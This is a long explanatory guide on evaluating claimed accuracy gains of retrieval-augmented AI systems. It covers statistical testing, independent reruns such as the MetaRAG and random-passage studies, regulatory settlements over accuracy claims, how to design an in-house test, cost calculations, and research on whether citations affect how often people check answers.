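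A test that treated every question as independent made all four results look significant. The researchers then ran a test that kept the questions from each combination of topics together. If two methods are equally good, the lead in each combination could just as easily have gone to the other method. With ten combinations, there are 1,024 ways to keep or reverse the leads, and the p-value is the share of these that would give an overall result at least as extreme as the real one.

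| Compared with | Field | Win rate of the new method | p-value, allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches | Computer science | 57.4% | 0.059 |
| Best matches | Materials science | 58.9% | 0.039 |
| Best matches without repetition | Computer science | 60.1% | 0.008 |
| Best matches without repetition | Materials science | 61.7% | 0.023 |

Three of the four p-values are still below 0.05. But four independent tests have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the researchers divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125. Only one result passed. The largest win rate, 61.7% in materials science, did not pass because the new method's lead was less consistent across topics in that field.

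Grouping alone therefore removed only one of the four results, and correcting for the number of tests removed two more. The grouping was also fairly mild. Win rates had a standard deviation of about 12 points across combinations, and chance alone would produce about 11 with 20 questions in each. Some of the lost confidence comes from having only ten combinations in each field, which is very few for estimating how much results vary between topics. Adding topics would help more than adding questions about the same topics.

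### Different results from the same system

A system can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and search results change. A judge may also grade the same answer differently. One run cannot show how much the accuracy score varies as a result.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measured the variation in a small RAG system by running each configuration three times on 500 questions, with about a fifth of the retrieved passages replaced by random ones. The scores for word overlap with the reference answers had a standard deviation of about 1 point out of 100, so single runs of two equally good systems could easily differ by 2 points.

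Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, all of which came from the random passages because the model always chose its most likely words. A commercial system's scores could vary more or less. In the same study, changing the settings affected scores far more than repeating a run did. In one configuration without random passages, retrieving five passages instead of three lowered the score from 55.6 to 24.2.

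Repeating a test ten times on the same 250 questions shows how stable the answers are, but it does not replace testing on more questions. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which tests a retrieval system based on cause-and-effect graphs, treats variation between runs and variation between questions separately. It reports the spread over five runs, then tests the differences between systems with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gain for each. The system's leads over several competitors were statistically significant, but its closest comparisons were statistical ties. Small differences are not always noise, since the system's 1.1-point deficit to FastGraphRAG on medical questions was also statistically significant.

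Some gains are clearly larger than the variation between runs. *HyperSU* (2026) compares a graph-based method with two similar ones over nine runs each. The method's smallest gain was 2.7 points, about four times the standard deviation. This is good evidence that the gain was not due to a lucky run, but it doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested public chatbots by asking leading AI models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable and accurate throughout, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. A test on a single day could have made such a model look more or less accurate than it was over the whole period.

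In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing an article on each, then again afterwards. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window gave corrected answers the second time. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

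Some of these changes were not random, because several of the corrected answers cited the new articles. This is another reason to test both systems at about the same time.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. The objection matters for judging how well Full Fact's results describe the current consumer product. But fact checks of those claims were online by the time Google tried them, so its retest does not show how the website would have answered before the fact checks appeared.

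## Look for reruns by other people

A result is more convincing when people with no stake in it have checked it. Even a test with a fair baseline, suitable questions and careful grading can produce a figure that nobody else can reproduce, because developers rarely write down every setting they used and tend to stop adjusting a system once it does well.

### What each kind of check shows

| Check | What success shows | What failure shows |
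|---|---|---|
| Running the original code again on the same data | The code produces the published number, including any mistakes in it | Something outside the code affected the result, or someone misreported it |
| Rebuilding the method from its description | The result does not depend on one team's software | The description is incomplete, or one of the two versions has a fault |
| Testing the claim on new questions, documents or models | The claim holds more widely | The claim is narrower than it sounded, though the original result may be correct |

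The names for these checks vary. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, an essay by the search researcher Jimmy Lin (2018), quotes the definitions that the Association for Computing Machinery used at the time. A result was "replicable" if another group could obtain it with the original team's materials, and "reproducible" if the group could obtain it with its own materials. Papers with "reproducibility" in the title often combine several checks, so readers need to look at what the researchers did.

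Outsiders can usually make only the last check on a commercial product, because its code and documents are private. They may also change the system when they do, as dbt Labs did when it repeated part of data.world's test using its own semantic layer.

### An older record of gains that did not add up

Search researchers had this problem long before RAG. In 2009, Timothy Armstrong and colleagues surveyed a decade of papers on ranking documents for a query. Most of the papers reported improvements, but Armstrong's team found no evidence that the technology had improved over the period. They blamed much of this on weak baselines.

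An improvement to a weak system may not carry over to a strong one. A method for finding documents that use a synonym of the query word will raise the score of a search engine that matches only exact words, but it may add nothing to one that already handles synonyms. Ten papers could each report a 5% gain over the same weak engine, yet combining all ten methods might work only slightly better than using the best one alone.

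Ten years later, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) checked whether the field had changed. It collected 109 papers with results on Robust04, a test set from a 2004 competition with 249 search topics and a collection of news articles. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

- In 36 papers, the baseline scored below the median entry in the 2004 competition.
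- In 65 papers, even the best result was below that of RM3, an established method that expands the query with words from the first documents found, on its default settings.
- Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009.

Some of these papers were about speed or other matters rather than record scores. Still, a reader who added up the published gains would have expected steady progress, and the scores show none.

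The researchers then added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned version of RM3. Four brought no significant improvement. The fifth, DRMM, raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. Its developers had originally reported a gain about twice as large, from 0.255 to 0.279, over a weaker baseline. The test used one software package's versions of the models, and better versions might have produced larger gains.

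Lin had found something similar in a paper that reported 0.297 for its neural model and 0.287 for the RM3 baseline. When he tuned RM3 carefully, it also reached 0.297. He suspects that researchers put less effort into tuning baselines because a stronger baseline makes their own method look less impressive.

This record is a poor guide to today's retrievers. Lin withdrew his doubts about a year after his first essay, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing rapid progress. Yang and colleagues had trained their models on little data, whereas many current retrievers learn from vast collections of text. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with an embedding retriever than with keyword search, which would have been hard to predict from the 2019 study. However, the strong results of DOS RAG against more complex methods suggest that weak baselines are still common.

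### MetaRAG rebuilt

MetaRAG, a system published in 2024, checks its own answers. A language model first answers from retrieved passages, and a smaller model answers the same question separately. If the two answers are too different, the system checks whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning is sound. It then searches again or revises the answer, for up to five rounds.

Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, followed MetaRAG's published set-up as closely as they could. They had its code but not its prompts for the competing methods, so they rebuilt those prompts. Both studies used GPT-3.5 and 500 questions from each of two similar datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows the share of answers that matched the reference answer exactly.

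| | Ordinary RAG | Best other competitor | MetaRAG | MetaRAG's lead over ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original | 24.6% | 31.4% | 37.8% | 13.2 points |
| HotpotQA, rebuilt | 30.8% | 33.6% | 34.2% | 3.4 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, original | 18.8% | 31.8% | 42.8% | 24.0 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, rebuilt | 28.9% | 31.2% | 33.4% | 4.5 points |

MetaRAG still came first on this measure, but its lead over ordinary RAG shrank by about three-quarters on HotpotQA and four-fifths on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of the lead disappeared because ordinary RAG, the baseline, scored higher than in the original study. On HotpotQA, it scored 6.2 points higher, while MetaRAG scored 3.6 points lower. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, ordinary RAG's rise and MetaRAG's drop were about equal.

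On HotpotQA, MetaRAG's lead over the best competitor was only 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500. The study marks this difference as statistically significant, but the 95% interval for a lead of three questions includes zero even in the most favourable case. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, two competitors scored slightly higher than MetaRAG for word overlap with the reference answer, though those differences were not significant. The evidence that MetaRAG beats ordinary RAG is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats every other multi-step method.

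The rebuilt version may also understate what MetaRAG can do. The original team had not released its 500 questions, so Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková drew new ones at random. Scores near 35% can easily differ by up to 6 points between two samples of that size, which is enough to explain MetaRAG's lower score on HotpotQA, but not its 9.4-point drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

MetaRAG starts its self-check when the similarity between the two answers falls below a threshold. The original study's threshold of 0.4 had also gone out of date, and lowering it to 0.2 raised the rebuilt system's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 33.4% to 38.1%. That would double its lead over ordinary RAG to 9.2 points, but the researchers chose the new threshold using the same questions they used for scoring.

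The released code also contained a reranker that the original paper never mentioned. When Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková added a reranker they chose, BGE, MetaRAG reached 38.8% on HotpotQA, slightly above the original score. An unreported component may explain part of the mismatch. But ordinary RAG had no reranker in this test, so the result does not show how large MetaRAG's lead would be if both had one.

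The study also found that answering the 500 HotpotQA questions cost $1.30 with ordinary RAG and $37.66 with MetaRAG, which called the language model about 15 times per question. MetaRAG's 3.4-point lead amounts to 17 more exact matches, at an extra cost of roughly $2 each.

### When random passages seemed to help

A result can be reproduced in an exact repeat of the experiment and still apply only under narrow conditions. In 2024, Florin Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random, irrelevant documents to the prompt could make a RAG system up to about 35% more accurate, although designers had assumed the opposite.

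Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, first repeated the experiments and found the same pattern. The model Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly with only the correct passage in its prompt, and 58.7% with 14 random passages placed before that passage.

The original instructions told the model to answer in at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents contained no answer, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues suspected that these limits were lowering the scores. They tried newer models, then removed the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, raised the cut-off to 100 tokens and used the models' chat format.

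| Correct answers, without and with 14 random passages | Original instructions and limit | Revised instructions and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

Llama 3's 53-point rise under the original instructions is poor evidence for the claim, because longer prompts happened to produce fewer malformed replies. When the prompt held only the correct passage, about three-quarters of the model's replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens". Under the revised instructions, every model did slightly worse with random passages than without them.

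The revised set-up did not settle everything. With a different wording, Qwen2.5 gained about 2 points from random passages. The original study had also tested passages from a real retriever, which is closer to ordinary use, but Mazuryk and colleagues repeated that test only with Llama 2 and the old instructions. In their repeat, adding 15 random passages to four from a keyword retriever raised accuracy from 20.6% to 29.5%. Nobody has shown whether this gain would persist with better instructions, but the other results give good reason to doubt it.

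### Does the position of a passage matter?

Many developers arrange passages carefully because earlier studies found that models miss evidence in the middle of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle". The effect can be large in older models. In the rerun by Mazuryk and colleagues, Llama 2 was given 14 random passages along with the correct one. It answered 58.7% of questions correctly when the correct passage was next to the question, but only 33.7% when it was in the middle.

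*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) retested such claims with current models. The choice of questions was a major source of variation, because small sets could hide or exaggerate the effect of passage order. The researchers therefore drew repeated samples of different sizes to find how many questions gave a stable result. They also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its narrow range of questions and its reliance on LLM judges. With a real retriever, the effects of passage order and prompt length depended strongly on retrieval quality and the model.

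Other recent results are consistent with this. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no effect of position when Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up simple facts in prompts of almost a million tokens. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), leading models scored close to 100% on artificial questions that combined two facts, at nearly all lengths up to a million characters. But *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and all three used the evidence less as the prompt grew. A gain from reordering passages for a small model may therefore disappear when a customer moves to a larger one.

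### Why reruns give different results

People often suspect the search step when a rerun gives different results. To save time, most systems look for approximately the closest passages instead of comparing the question with every passage, and some search methods involve random choices. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReproRAG, a tool for measuring how much this affects results. When the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's "random" choices) were fixed, each of six search methods returned identical results in five runs. Using a graphics processor or spreading the documents over four computers made no difference.

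Changing the embedding model greatly changed the search results. The researchers gave three models the same 100 questions and 5,000 documents and compared the first 50 results. Any two models had only 43% to 54% of those results in common, so a tester who replaces the original embedding model is clearly running a different system. The study did not generate answers, and few questions have 50 useful passages in so small a collection, so these figures don't show that half the answers would change.

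Changes to the corpus can also change the results of a rerun. When the researchers added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, roughly 80% of the earlier top results remained, in the same relative order. Even a perfectly consistent search would be expected to lose about a fifth of them, because the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and would take that share of the top places if they were as relevant as the old ones. On the live web, such changes happen without the tester's knowledge.

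Language models change too. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times after its release, and Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková suggest that this may be why some baselines scored higher in 2026. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the experiment exactly. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

Unpublished prompts can affect a baseline's results as much as the new method's. Self-Ask, a baseline for MetaRAG that breaks a question into smaller ones, beat ordinary RAG on both question sets in the original study but lost to it on both in Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková's reproduction. They had to write the Self-Ask prompt from a published description, so they could not tell whether the original ranking was wrong or their prompt was worse.

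Small omissions in a paper can have similar effects. MetaRAG's description mentions both keyword and embedding search, but not how the system merges their results. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that splitting and filtering the documents with a chunk size of 80 removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions before any search took place. With a chunk size of 140, it removed only three. If a paper leaves out the chunk size, someone who guesses wrong could lose up to 4 points of accuracy and mistakenly attribute the loss to the retriever.

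Often the quickest remedy is to ask the original team. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková emailed MetaRAG's developers three times and received no reply.

### What the recent record looks like

Reruns can lead to better methods as well as smaller claimed gains. ECIR's *Reproducibility II* (2026), the programme for a session at the European Conference on Information Retrieval, includes a study that reproduced several retrieval methods storing many embeddings per document. The researchers replaced the methods' first search step with a simpler one, which made retrieval over 24 times faster with equal or better quality.

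Another study in the session examined HNSW, a popular method for fast approximate search that links similar passages in a graph with several layers. Blaise Munyampirwa and colleagues found that a single-layer graph was just as fast and accurate on the kind of data that embedding models produce, and used less memory. HNSW works as well as its users believe, but the layers do not seem to contribute to its speed or accuracy on this kind of data.

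A third rerun compared two studies that reached opposite conclusions about facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. DynamicQA found that retrieved text was less effective at changing a model's answers about such facts than about others, and MULAN found that it was more effective. Ritajit Dey and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's data. MULAN's conclusion held for its own data under both methods, while DynamicQA's data gave mixed results under MULAN's method. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the two sets of questions.

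| Original claim | Who checked it | What held | What shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ranking models improve search on Robust04 | Yang and colleagues | One of five models improved a strong baseline | The other four brought no significant gain |
| MetaRAG beats ordinary RAG by 13.2 and 24.0 points | Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková | MetaRAG still led | The leads fell to 3.4 and 4.5 points |
| Random passages improve answers | Mazuryk and colleagues | The effect appeared under the original settings | It mostly vanished with better instructions |
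| The order and number of passages affect answers | *Lost in the Evidence?* | Both can matter | The effects vary with the questions, retriever and model |
| HNSW needs its layers | Munyampirwa and colleagues | Its speed and accuracy | The benefit of the layers |
| LightRAG clearly beats simple retrieval | Zeng and colleagues | Two other graph-based systems had modest leads | LightRAG fell behind simple retrieval |
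| A knowledge graph triples accuracy on database questions | dbt Labs, with its own product | Structured definitions still helped | With newer models, the ratio fell below 1.2 |

### How far the record can be generalized

Researchers choose which claims to check, so this table is not evidence that most gains shrink by three-quarters. A surprising result, such as the benefit of random passages, attracts more attention than an expected one, and nobody is likely to write a paper confirming that a reranker helped by 2 points. A few groups also produce much of the work. IRLab (2026), a research group at the University of Amsterdam, lists its papers at SIGIR 2026, a leading search conference, and at least three of the titles announce a reproduction, including *The Powerless Noise*. One group's interests can therefore noticeably affect which claims get a second test there.

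Selective publication can also make gains shrink in reruns. Suppose many teams develop methods that each truly improve accuracy by 2 points, and their tests have a standard error of 2 points. If they publish only gains of at least 4 points, about one team in six will publish, and the average published gain will be about 5 points. Accurate reruns of those methods will average a gain of 2 points, even though every team reported its result honestly. Large gains from small tests are therefore the most likely to shrink, while a large gain measured on thousands of questions should change much less if the conditions stay the same.

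Published reruns rarely cover commercial claims. Lin points out that academics cannot rerun results that depend on a search company's private data, and that rival companies are unlikely to publish their attempts. When companies test each other's products, as Mem0 and Zep did, each has an interest in the result. The absence of a failed or successful rerun is no evidence of whether a vendor's figure is right.

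Now suppose an independent tester writes 250 new questions like those in the vendor's test.

| Test | Older model wrong | Vendor's product wrong | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's 250 questions | 50 | 20 | 60% | 12.0 points |
| Independent tester's 250 questions | 45 | 27 | 40% | 7.2 points |
| Both together | 95 | 47 | 51% | 9.6 points |

A drop from 60% to 40% is weak evidence of a failed rerun, because the two absolute gains differ by only 4.8 points, about one standard error of that difference. Both tests are consistent with a true gain of around 10 points. If the vendor would have advertised its own test whatever the result, the combined figure of 51% is the best estimate. If it would have withheld a poor result, the independent test alone is the fairer guide, although its 40% is very uncertain because it comes from only 250 questions.

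## Ask for missing details and run your own test

Outsiders seldom rerun a commercial test, so a buyer usually has to ask the vendor for details missing from its announcement. The answers can greatly change the conclusion, as in the example of the invented vendor that reported 60% fewer wrong answers.

| Ask for | What the answer could change |
|---|---|
| The definition of an error, and how refusals count | Whether customers get more correct answers or mainly more refusals. The vendor's product gave 30 fewer wrong answers but only 10 more correct ones. |
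| Raw counts for each system, question by question if possible | Whether the gain is large enough to matter, and whether chance could explain it |
| The baseline's model, retriever, prompt and settings | How much of the gain comes from the product. Against simple retrieval, 60% became 29%. |
| The source and date of the questions, and who chose them | Whether the gain applies to the buyer's questions. Without the 40 complaints, it was 33%. |
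| Search logs and a list of blocked sites | Whether the product found the test answers online. With the leaking pages blocked, the reduction was 48%. |
| The grader, and how often people agreed with it | Whether the counted errors are real. Correcting for one imperfect judge raised the reduction to 80%. |
| The exact model versions and the date of the test | Whether the result describes the product now on sale |

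Buyers should also ask whether the vendor ran other tests and left them out.

A vendor may have good reasons to withhold its test questions. They may come from customers' private files, and publishing them would let other developers train on them. But the vendor can share its definition of an error, its counts and the baseline's settings without revealing the questions. It can also number the questions and list which ones each system got wrong.

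If the vendor refuses even that, its figure may still be true, but the buyer can't use it to estimate a benefit. Without information about the baseline, for example, the product's contribution could be anything from nothing to the full 60%. The buyer should then ignore the figure and rely on its own test.

### The Pieces settlement in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*). In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. He alleged that its accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology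 Firm*. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data.

Pieces told the publication that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately. It said the agreement concerned how it reported hallucinations, not whether its products were safe. It also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for the severity of errors in hospital summaries, and said its rate was based on an independently developed scale.

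The settlement imposed no fine and lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one year. Pieces must define any accuracy metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used to train the product, what the product is for, its known limitations and risks, and which misuses make errors more likely. Buyers can ask any vendor for the same information.

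The settlement leaves the true rate unknown, but we can calculate how much evidence such a claim needs. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patient records and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces' software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough to test, but checking them would be difficult. Even with a correct rate for severe errors, a hospital would not know how many lesser errors to expect.

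In a later case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised software that detected AI-written text with "98 percent" accuracy. Independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing, so the claim did not hold for the kind of text many customers had. The FTC's final order requires the company to have reliable evidence when it makes a claim and to keep that evidence. By that standard, a vendor that says it no longer has its test results is in a worse position than one that won't share its test questions.

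SafelyYou advertised that its system detects falls in care homes "with over 99% accuracy". The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, examined this and other claims in a case closed in August 2026, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* reports that the division found support for the 99% figure but recommended that SafelyYou disclose that it came from a single study. The law firm adds that before calling an AI product "proven" to deliver a result, advertisers should consider whether they can separate the product's effect from what people did. Weak baselines make it similarly hard to isolate the effect of retrieval.

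DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI promised clearer warnings about hallucinations, and the Italian Competition Authority closed its investigations of them in April 2026. It imposed no fines and did not find that the companies had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). Such warnings may have little effect. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

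Regulators have acted on only a few claims and are still working out what evidence to demand (Crowell, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). Buyers with a few weeks to spare can learn more by testing a system with their own questions.

### A small in-house test

1. Draw a random sample of real questions from search logs or support tickets before anyone sees the product's output. People who have watched a demonstration tend to pick questions that they already expect it to answer well or badly.
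2. Make sure that some of the questions have no answer in the documents. If the sample contains too few, add more and weight them accordingly.
3. Write the answer key. For each question, record the correct answer, the passage that supports it, the date of the document and whether a refusal is acceptable.
4. Set aside a random third of the questions as a reserve for the product's next version. Nobody should run any system on them until then.
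5. Run the product on the other questions in the same week as two baselines, one closed-book and one with simple retrieval. Save every answer and citation.
6. Remove product names and distinctive formatting, and shuffle the answers so that graders can't tell which system wrote them.
7. Have two experts grade each answer separately. They should grade correctness first, with the citations hidden, because the citations could give away the system. Then they should open the cited passages and grade support.
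8. Let the two experts discuss their disagreements, and ask a third person to decide any that remain. Reveal which system wrote each answer only after that.

Using a language model to write the questions saves time but can leave out unanswerable ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models can back up clinical claims with exact quotations, using 222 questions that a model wrote from the content of medical guidelines. That suited the purpose, but questions written this way are a poor test of whether a system refuses when it should. The researchers ran retrieval once and gave every model the same saved passages, so that only the models differed.

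Grading support separately takes extra work, but it is worth doing because citations are often poor. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports an expert evaluation in which only 41% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o, and 43% of those cited by a small Llama model, were relevant to the question.

Suppose a company considering the vendor's product collects 600 questions, keeps 200 in reserve and tests with the other 400. Three systems each answer those 400 questions, and two experts each grade all 1,200 answers. At two minutes per grade, the grading takes 80 hours of staff time, which costs $4,800 at $60 an hour.

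| System | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Current model, closed-book | 72 (18%) |
| Current model with simple retrieval | 40 (10%) |
| The vendor's product | 28 (7%) |

The product makes 61% fewer errors than the closed-book model, so the vendor's 60% figure was fair for that comparison. It makes 30% fewer errors than simple retrieval, a difference of 3 percentage points.

### Mistakes that spoil the test

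The most tempting mistake is to tune a system on the test questions, for example by looking at the failures, changing the prompt or the chunk size, and running the same questions again. The improvement will be partly real and partly luck. If a team tried 20 settings that all had a true error rate of 7%, and their results varied independently, the best one would probably show an error rate under 5% on 400 questions. In practice, the settings would fail on many of the same questions, which makes the false gain smaller. A team should tune its system on separate practice questions.

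Testing only easy questions hides differences between systems. If staff write the questions from memory, they tend to ask for facts that appear in one obvious passage, such as how many days of annual leave they get. Almost any retriever will find these, and the company may conclude that the cheapest system is as good as the rest. Real query logs also contain misspellings, vague requests and questions that need two documents to answer.

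A company can also easily update the corpus and forget the answer key. If the meal allowance rises from $50 to $65 and the key still has $50, graders will mark the correct answer wrong. Twelve outdated answers in a key of 400 could add 3 points to a system's error rate, as much as the product's whole lead over simple retrieval. They could also favour a system that still uses the old documents. To prevent this, the company can save a copy of the corpus with the key, or recheck an answer whenever someone edits the document behind it.

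### From error rates to a decision

Whether a 3-point gain is worth paying for depends on how many questions staff ask, what an error costs and how many errors they catch. Let

- *N* be the number of questions a month
- *e* the system's error rate
- *k* the share of answers that staff check
- *t* the share of errors that they catch when they check
- *h* the cost of checking one answer
- *L* the average cost of an undetected error
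- *P* the monthly price of the system.

If staff check right and wrong answers equally often, then

monthly cost = *P* + *Nkh* + *Ne*(1 − *kt*)*L*.

The average cost of an undetected error is the hardest figure to estimate, because most errors do little harm and a few are expensive. The estimate should include liability. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

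Suppose the company's staff ask 10,000 questions a month and check half the answers. Each check takes one minute, which costs $1. They catch 80% of the errors in the answers they check, and an undetected error costs $40 on average.

| Per month | Simple retrieval | The vendor's product |
|---|---|---|
| Price, including upkeep | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of 5,000 checks | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 700 |
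| Undetected wrong answers | 600 | 420 |
| Cost of undetected errors | $24,000 | $16,800 |
| Total | $31,000 | $29,800 |

The product saves $1,200 a month, assuming both systems refuse equally often. If one refuses more, the company should add the cost of finding those answers another way.

The saving is far from certain. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $2,400 a month, so the product must beat simple retrieval by at least 2.5 points to cover its extra monthly cost of $6,000. If simple retrieval alone failed on 22 questions and the product alone on 10, the 95% interval for the product's lead runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. The result could range from a loss of over $5,000 a month to a saving of nearly $8,000. A short contract, a lower price or a larger test would be more sensible than a three-year commitment.

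### Do people check less when answers have citations?

The calculation assumes that staff check half the answers whichever system they use. Citations could raise that share by making answers easier to check, or lower it by making them look more trustworthy.

People rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants could ask a chatbot anything they liked, and they checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Even people whose task is to judge accuracy may not check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang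 and Narechania, 2026), 12 students given that task with nine chatbots clicked on references, or held the mouse over them, less than 25% of the time.

Citations also raise trust in answers they don't support. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans, in which references increased trust just as much when the links were broken or invented.

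But higher trust does not necessarily mean that people accept more errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared AI answers, some of them wrong. When the answers came with no explanation, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones if there were no sources and 68.2% if there were. With sources, they also agreed with more of the correct answers (73.4% instead of 67.2%) and spent longer on the questions. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which a company can't take for granted. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

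The way a system presents evidence can also affect how people use sources and judge claims. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence appeared within the answer, for example in a drop-down box, than when it was behind a link. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a window showing the analysis behind a claim about data. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than without them.

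Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how long checking takes and how well it works. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from articles, after planting errors in about 30% of them. Each person saw the full article, three relevant passages or another model's explanation. This table's figures for the share of errors caught are calculated from the published averages.

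| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | about 41% |

People checked answers about 28% faster with passages and with no apparent loss of accuracy, though they did somewhat worse with them on answers that drew on several parts of an article. They were faster still with explanations but missed most of the errors. This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer.

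None of these experiments followed employees who use the same product every day. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies of real use are rare, and that most experiments measure whether people rely on an answer, not whether they check it. Employees might check less as they get used to a product that is usually right, or more if they are responsible for the result. The company should therefore calculate its costs under several assumptions about how often employees check.

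| Share of answers checked | Undetected errors, simple retrieval | Undetected errors, product | Total cost, simple retrieval | Total cost, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with either system | 600 | 420 | $31,000 | $29,800 |
| Half with simple retrieval, a fifth with the product | 600 | 588 | $31,000 | $33,520 |
| A fifth with either system | 840 | 588 | $37,600 | $33,520 |
| All with either system | 200 | 140 | $20,000 | $23,600 |

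If staff check only a fifth of the product's answers because it shows citations, almost as many errors get through as with simple retrieval, and the product costs $2,520 more a month. If simple retrieval also shows citations and staff check a fifth of its answers too, the product is the better choice by $4,080, because accuracy is worth more when people catch fewer errors.

The cheapest option in the table is simple retrieval with a check of every answer. At the product's 7% error rate, a $1 check prevents $2.24 of losses on average, and it prevents more with the less accurate system. Checking every answer pays for itself unless the error rate falls below about 3%. Staff may not keep checking every answer, so a company that chooses this option has to find out whether they do.

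The company can collect the missing figures during a trial period. It can log how often staff open the cited passages and, as Irons and colleagues did, plant known errors in a practice exercise to measure how many of them staff catch. It can also ask the vendor to show the supporting passage beside each answer, which made checks 28% faster in the experiment. If that also made them 28% cheaper, 5,000 checks a month would cost $1,400 less, which is more than the $1,200 the product was expected to save.

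## A full assessment: AI legal research tools

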